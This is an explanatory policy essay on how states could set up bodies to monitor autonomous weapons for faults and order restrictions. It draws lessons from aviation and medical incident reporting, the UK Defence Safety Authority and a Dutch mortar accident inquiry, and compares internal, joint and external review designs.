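The reports existed, and so did the total needed to calculate a rate from them. The NTSB blamed the accident partly on the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Data and SMS Presentation* (2026) adds that there was no standard definition of a close encounter, and that helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision warning. The Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports and took little part in the reporting systems, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. A review body for weapons would need an official who must answer each warning by a fixed date, and it could not rely on military units to volunteer their data.

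Aviation learns from failure better than most industries, but the reasons it does so hold less well in war, to varying degrees. Pilots, airlines and manufacturers all lose when an aircraft crashes, so they share an interest in preventing crashes. A drone's mistakes usually don't endanger the crew that launches it unless it attacks friendly forces, so the crew has a strong interest in preventing friendly fire but a weaker one in preventing civilian deaths. Crash investigators can normally reach the wreckage, but a drone's target may be behind enemy lines. Public accident reports put pressure on whoever has to act, but a public report on a weapon would help the enemy to deceive it. Unlike the weather, the enemy can also adapt to the findings.

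These differences hinder confidential reporting less than investigation at the scene, because confidential reporting needs only the force's own people, and rules can reduce their fear of blame. Even enemies have some interest in sharing information about incidents. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have suggested an international agreement on incidents involving military autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack and starts a war. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which discusses the idea, lists the obstacles to sharing information about AI incidents more generally. It is unclear what counts as an incident, why anyone would take part, and how the parties could make sure that reports were accurate.

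### Medicine: compulsory reports and the power to withdraw

Medical regulators depend less on goodwill. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns its device may have caused a death or serious injury must generally tell the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days if the danger requires immediate action to protect the public. Hospitals have to report too. The FDA can restrict a device, order a recall or withdraw its approval. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, but they know the FDA can use these powers if they refuse.

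The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year but still misses many problems, because doctors are busy and often cannot tell whether the product or the illness caused the harm. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported.

Reporting that poor would cripple the monitoring of weapons. The invented force of ten units hits the wrong target nine times a month. If each wrong strike had only a 6 percent chance of producing a report, the chance of a month with no reports at all would be

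$$0.94^{9}=0.57$$

Medicine's best answer to this is the registry, which records every use of a product, not just the failures. The National Joint Registry for England and Wales records hip replacements and any later operation to replace the implant. In 2010 its data showed that about one in eight patients with a metal hip called the ASR needed another operation within five years, far more than with other hips. A surgeon who had fitted only a dozen of them might not have noticed anything unusual. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the ASR worldwide that August.

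A military registry of launches could work in the same way, but outcomes are easier to trace in medicine. Patients with a painful hip go back to a hospital, which has a record of the implant. The family of someone killed by a drone seldom knows which weapon it was, and may live somewhere the force cannot enter or among people it does not want to hear from. Recall notices and lawsuits also put public pressure on medical manufacturers, while secrecy removes most of that pressure from weapons makers. Compulsory reporting and the power to withdraw a product are easier to maintain in wartime, because a state can impose both on its own forces and contractors, although commanders will argue, sometimes rightly, that losing the weapon is more dangerous than keeping it.

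### Three places to put the body

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026) divides safety checks into three "lines of defence" by how far the checker is from the work. Those doing the work check themselves, those managing it check them, and people wholly independent of that part of defence check both. A review body could sit inside the service that uses the weapon, in a joint defence organisation, or outside the ministry.

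#### Inside the service

An army or air force could create a unit of analysts, engineers and a lawyer under the chief of that service. The unit would have the records within minutes, know how soldiers use the weapon in practice, and be able to get a restriction imposed quickly. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *HSE in Defence Policy Statement*, the most senior leader of a service can already stop an activity whose risk to life is intolerable and refer it to the minister.

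The same leader also needs the weapon to win battles. A unit that reports to that leader may find it hard to keep saying that a popular drone is unsafe.

#### A joint defence body

Britain's Defence Safety Authority is a working example of a body inside a defence ministry but separate from the forces it checks. It regulates safety and environmental protection and investigates accidents, but does not review weapons under international humanitarian law. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) puts a three-star officer in charge, promises freedom from undue operational pressure, and gives that officer direct access to the defence minister. The authority's powers apply wherever British forces operate.

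The Defence Safety Authority's inspectors can stop an activity on the spot, even with a spoken order, if they see an immediate risk to life. They don't have to show that anyone broke a rule. *DSA 01.3 Enforcement* (2025), published by the authority, also sets deadlines for appeals. If everyone uses all the time allowed, an appeal takes 70 working days, and the stop order normally remains in force throughout. That arrangement would suit a weapon with a suspected fault, because the units appealing could not keep using it during the appeal.

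The British rule has a large exception, which lets an operational commander carry on if the benefit to the operation outweighs the remaining risk. Some such exception is unavoidable in war. But the rule comes from a system that mainly protects the forces' own people, and a commander may need closer supervision when the lives at risk are those of foreign villagers rather than the commander's own troops.

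The Defence Safety Authority's influence has limits. The *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) records that its open enforcement actions rose from 35 to 44 in the year to March 2026, with 20 added and 11 closed. One improvement notice to the Navy had been open since 2021. The number of investigators' recommendations still open, however, fell from 467 to 394. The authority also issued urgent safety advice before its inquiries had finished, which a weapons review body would need to do routinely. But it saw little collective action by the ministry's senior safety committee on its previous annual report, and it names the shortage of qualified staff as the most persistent obstacle to improvement across defence. A weapons review body would find recruiting at least as hard, because it would need people who understand neural networks, weapons and the law.

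#### Outside the ministry

The Dutch Safety Board, a civilian body that chooses its own cases and does not assign blame, investigated a mortar shell that exploded too early during an exercise in Mali on 6 July 2016, killing two Dutch soldiers and badly injuring another. The board concluded in 2017 that moisture and heat had produced unstable crystals in the detonator, and that the defense ministry had not followed its own rules on buying and storing ammunition. DW's *Dutch defense minister resigns over peacekeeper deaths* reports that the ministry had skipped checks when it bought the shells in 2006 because it believed American forces had already tested them, although the contract did not guarantee this. The minister resigned, and it is hard to imagine an investigation by a unit inside the Dutch army producing that result.

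The ministry's own inquiry blamed a manufacturing fault instead, and the board struggled to get the information it needed to settle the matter. The Dutch Safety Board's *Mortierongeval Mali 2016* (2022) says the board depended on the military police for evidence from the scene. The minister had proposed tests on 43 shells left at the soldiers' base, but 35 had already been destroyed in a demolition after a miscommunication, and nobody could find the other eight. The military police investigated the cause again in 2018 and 2019, but the board learned of this only in October 2021, from a radio programme. After reopening the case, it accused the ministry, the military police and prosecutors of withholding what they knew, according to NL Times' *Military, Ministry withheld details about fatal mortar accident; Relatives angry*.

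All this happened in an allied country, at a site the Dutch could visit, and the victims were their own soldiers. The law would have to give an external body for autonomous weapons a right to the records, and require the force to preserve them, from the day a report arrives.

Security clearance alone will not provide that right. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared committees that oversee defence or intelligence in six democracies to see which could lawfully be told within 72 hours that an autonomous cyber weapon had been launched. Only the American intelligence committees might qualify, and only for some operations. In several of the other countries, the law that lets a committee see secrets also bars it from examining particular or ongoing operations. These findings depend on the paper's interpretation of the statutes, but the Australian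 wording it quotes is hard to read any other way, since it excludes operations that "have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken".

Canada's law is a better model. A minister can stop a committee from reviewing an ongoing operation if the review would harm national security, but has to give reasons, and the bar ends with the operation. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start. They also note that if officials have to report only after reaching a certain conclusion, they can avoid reporting by never reaching it. The same applies to weapons faults, so units should have to send in every engagement record, whether or not anyone has decided there is a fault.

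| | Unit inside the service | Joint defence body | External body with cleared staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Immediate, but only to its own service's records | All services, if records arrive automatically | Depends on its statute and on what others have preserved |
| Independence | Weak: it answers to the weapon's user | Fair: it has its own charter but shares a minister with the user | Strong |
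| Technical skill | Knows the weapon and the units best | Can pool scarce specialists | Has to borrow many of them, as the Dutch board did from the research organisation TNO |
| Speed | Hours | A day or two | Weeks or months |
| Power to suspend use | Through its commander | Its own, subject to an operational exception | Usually only a recommendation |

### One report, three routes

Suppose that on a Monday a drone running software version 4.2 destroys a farm trailer that it classified as a missile launcher. A piloted drone films the wreck. The launch station fills in most of the incident form, which, like the template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), has fields for the model version, the intended and actual use, and the level of autonomy. The times below are estimates that assume each body is well run.

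If the army has a strong unit of its own, an analyst there has the form within an hour. The analyst searches stored images from other platoons and finds two more trailers that units had reported as launchers. By evening the army's chief has banned version 4.2 near farms, and on Tuesday the developer reproduces the error. But the marines use the same software and don't hear about the error until Friday, because nobody in the army is responsible for telling them. Whether the legal reviewer hears about it at all depends on the army's lawyer.

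A joint body gets the form when the army does. It takes until Tuesday to issue an order because its analysts first have to check records from two services, but the order also covers the marines. The legal reviewer receives the file automatically. On Wednesday, a corps commander wants to use the drones anyway to stop an armoured attack across farmland. In the strongest version of this design, the commander can authorise this only in writing, for that area and for 48 hours, with copies to the minister and the reviewer. The reviewer cannot block the drones' use but can see how often commanders use the exception.

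Now suppose that nobody films the wreck. The platoon reports a destroyed launcher, and neither military body has any reason to open a case. The farmer's family sends photographs to a monitoring group, which passes them to the external body. Over three weeks, its security-cleared investigators match the place and time to a launch record and obtain the image that triggered the attack, which shows a trailer. The investigators cannot ground the drone themselves, but the law requires the minister to restrict it within two days or explain the refusal to a parliamentary committee in closed session.

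The joint body should do the daily work, because it can respond quickly and has authority over every service. An external body is too slow for that and should focus on outside complaints and spot checks of cases the military has closed. A small country may not have enough specialists for both bodies, but it could have an existing audit office check closed cases, provided some of the office's staff have clearance.

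### What the lawyers should not have to decide

A review body will be given questions that no one else wants to answer. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, Michael Meier, a law of war adviser to the US Army, argued against leaving them all to lawyers. He was discussing the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Lawyers can say whether a weapon is lawful, but they are not ethicists, and they often see the weapon at only a few points in its development. If everything is left to their review, the engineers and managers who could have fixed a problem earlier may stop looking for it. Meier would prefer a team of senior officials, technologists, lawyers and ethicists.

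Many military AI systems never undergo a legal weapons review. In a US Army demonstration in 2020, three linked systems turned sensor data into targets and matched them to weapons, cutting the time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. A commander still chose what to attack, so by Meier's account none of the three counted as a weapon requiring review. A standing body that covers only reviewed weapons could trace a wrong strike to bad target data but have no authority over the software that produced it. Its remit should therefore include any system found to have contributed to a wrong strike, whether or not that system was reviewed as a weapon.

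The legal reviewer should continue to decide whether the approval stands. Engineers should decide whether a repair works, and commanders and ministers should answer for the risks they accept. Meier's argument is a good reason to divide the work, but members of a divided body can each assume that another has dealt with the difficult part, so every case needs one named person who cannot close it until the others have signed.

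A national review body cannot settle every question about autonomous weapons. Goussac and Liivoja point out that legal review applies existing law. It does not create new rules or get countries to agree on how to read the ones they have. A reviewer might well approve a drone that picks out enemy soldiers correctly 999 times in 1,000. Someone who believes that a machine should never select a person to kill would object just as strongly if the drone made no mistakes, so monitoring data would not settle the argument. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

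If monitoring data from several countries showed that these weapons kept failing near civilians after repeated repairs, a ban on using them near civilians would have stronger support. But governments could misuse a review body by presenting its existence as proof that a weapon is acceptable.

### How to tell whether it works

The most useful measure is the time from the first report of a fault until every affected unit has a restriction it can follow. The Patriot warning of 1991 would not have ended that period, because it was too vague to follow. In the invented force, the fault causes about six extra wrong strikes a month, so each week of delay adds one or two. The body should publish the slowest case as well as the average, because one forgotten fault can do more damage than many handled on time.

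The share of engagements with a verified outcome matters almost as much, because it affects the chance that anyone will notice the fault. The force verified 20 percent of its 300 monthly engagements and set its alarm at three errors, which gave it a 27 percent chance of detecting the fault. If it verified 40 percent and set the alarm at four errors, the chance would rise to 49 percent, with false alarms still at about 3 percent. The body should give separate figures for towns, open country and flights without a radio link, because a force could otherwise reach 40 percent by checking only the easy cases.

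Other measures would show whether the findings have any effect:

- how many wrong strikes happen from a known cause after the first warning
- what share of launches use an approved software version within the approved conditions of use
- how often commanders invoke the operational exception, and for how long
- how old the open cases are, which the British totals of 20 opened and 11 closed do not reveal

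The body can also test its own reporting system. A few times a year, an official could insert an invented fault report, with realistic images, and measure how long it takes to reach the developer, the legal reviewer and a platoon at the front. The official would have to stop the exercise before anyone grounded a real weapon. These drills would provide data on reporting times even in peacetime, when there are few engagements to learn from.

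The number of fault reports is a poor target. It should rise when a new body starts work, because units begin to report faults they used to keep quiet about. If a minister promises to reduce the number, it will probably fall whether or not the weapons improve, because units can report fewer faults.
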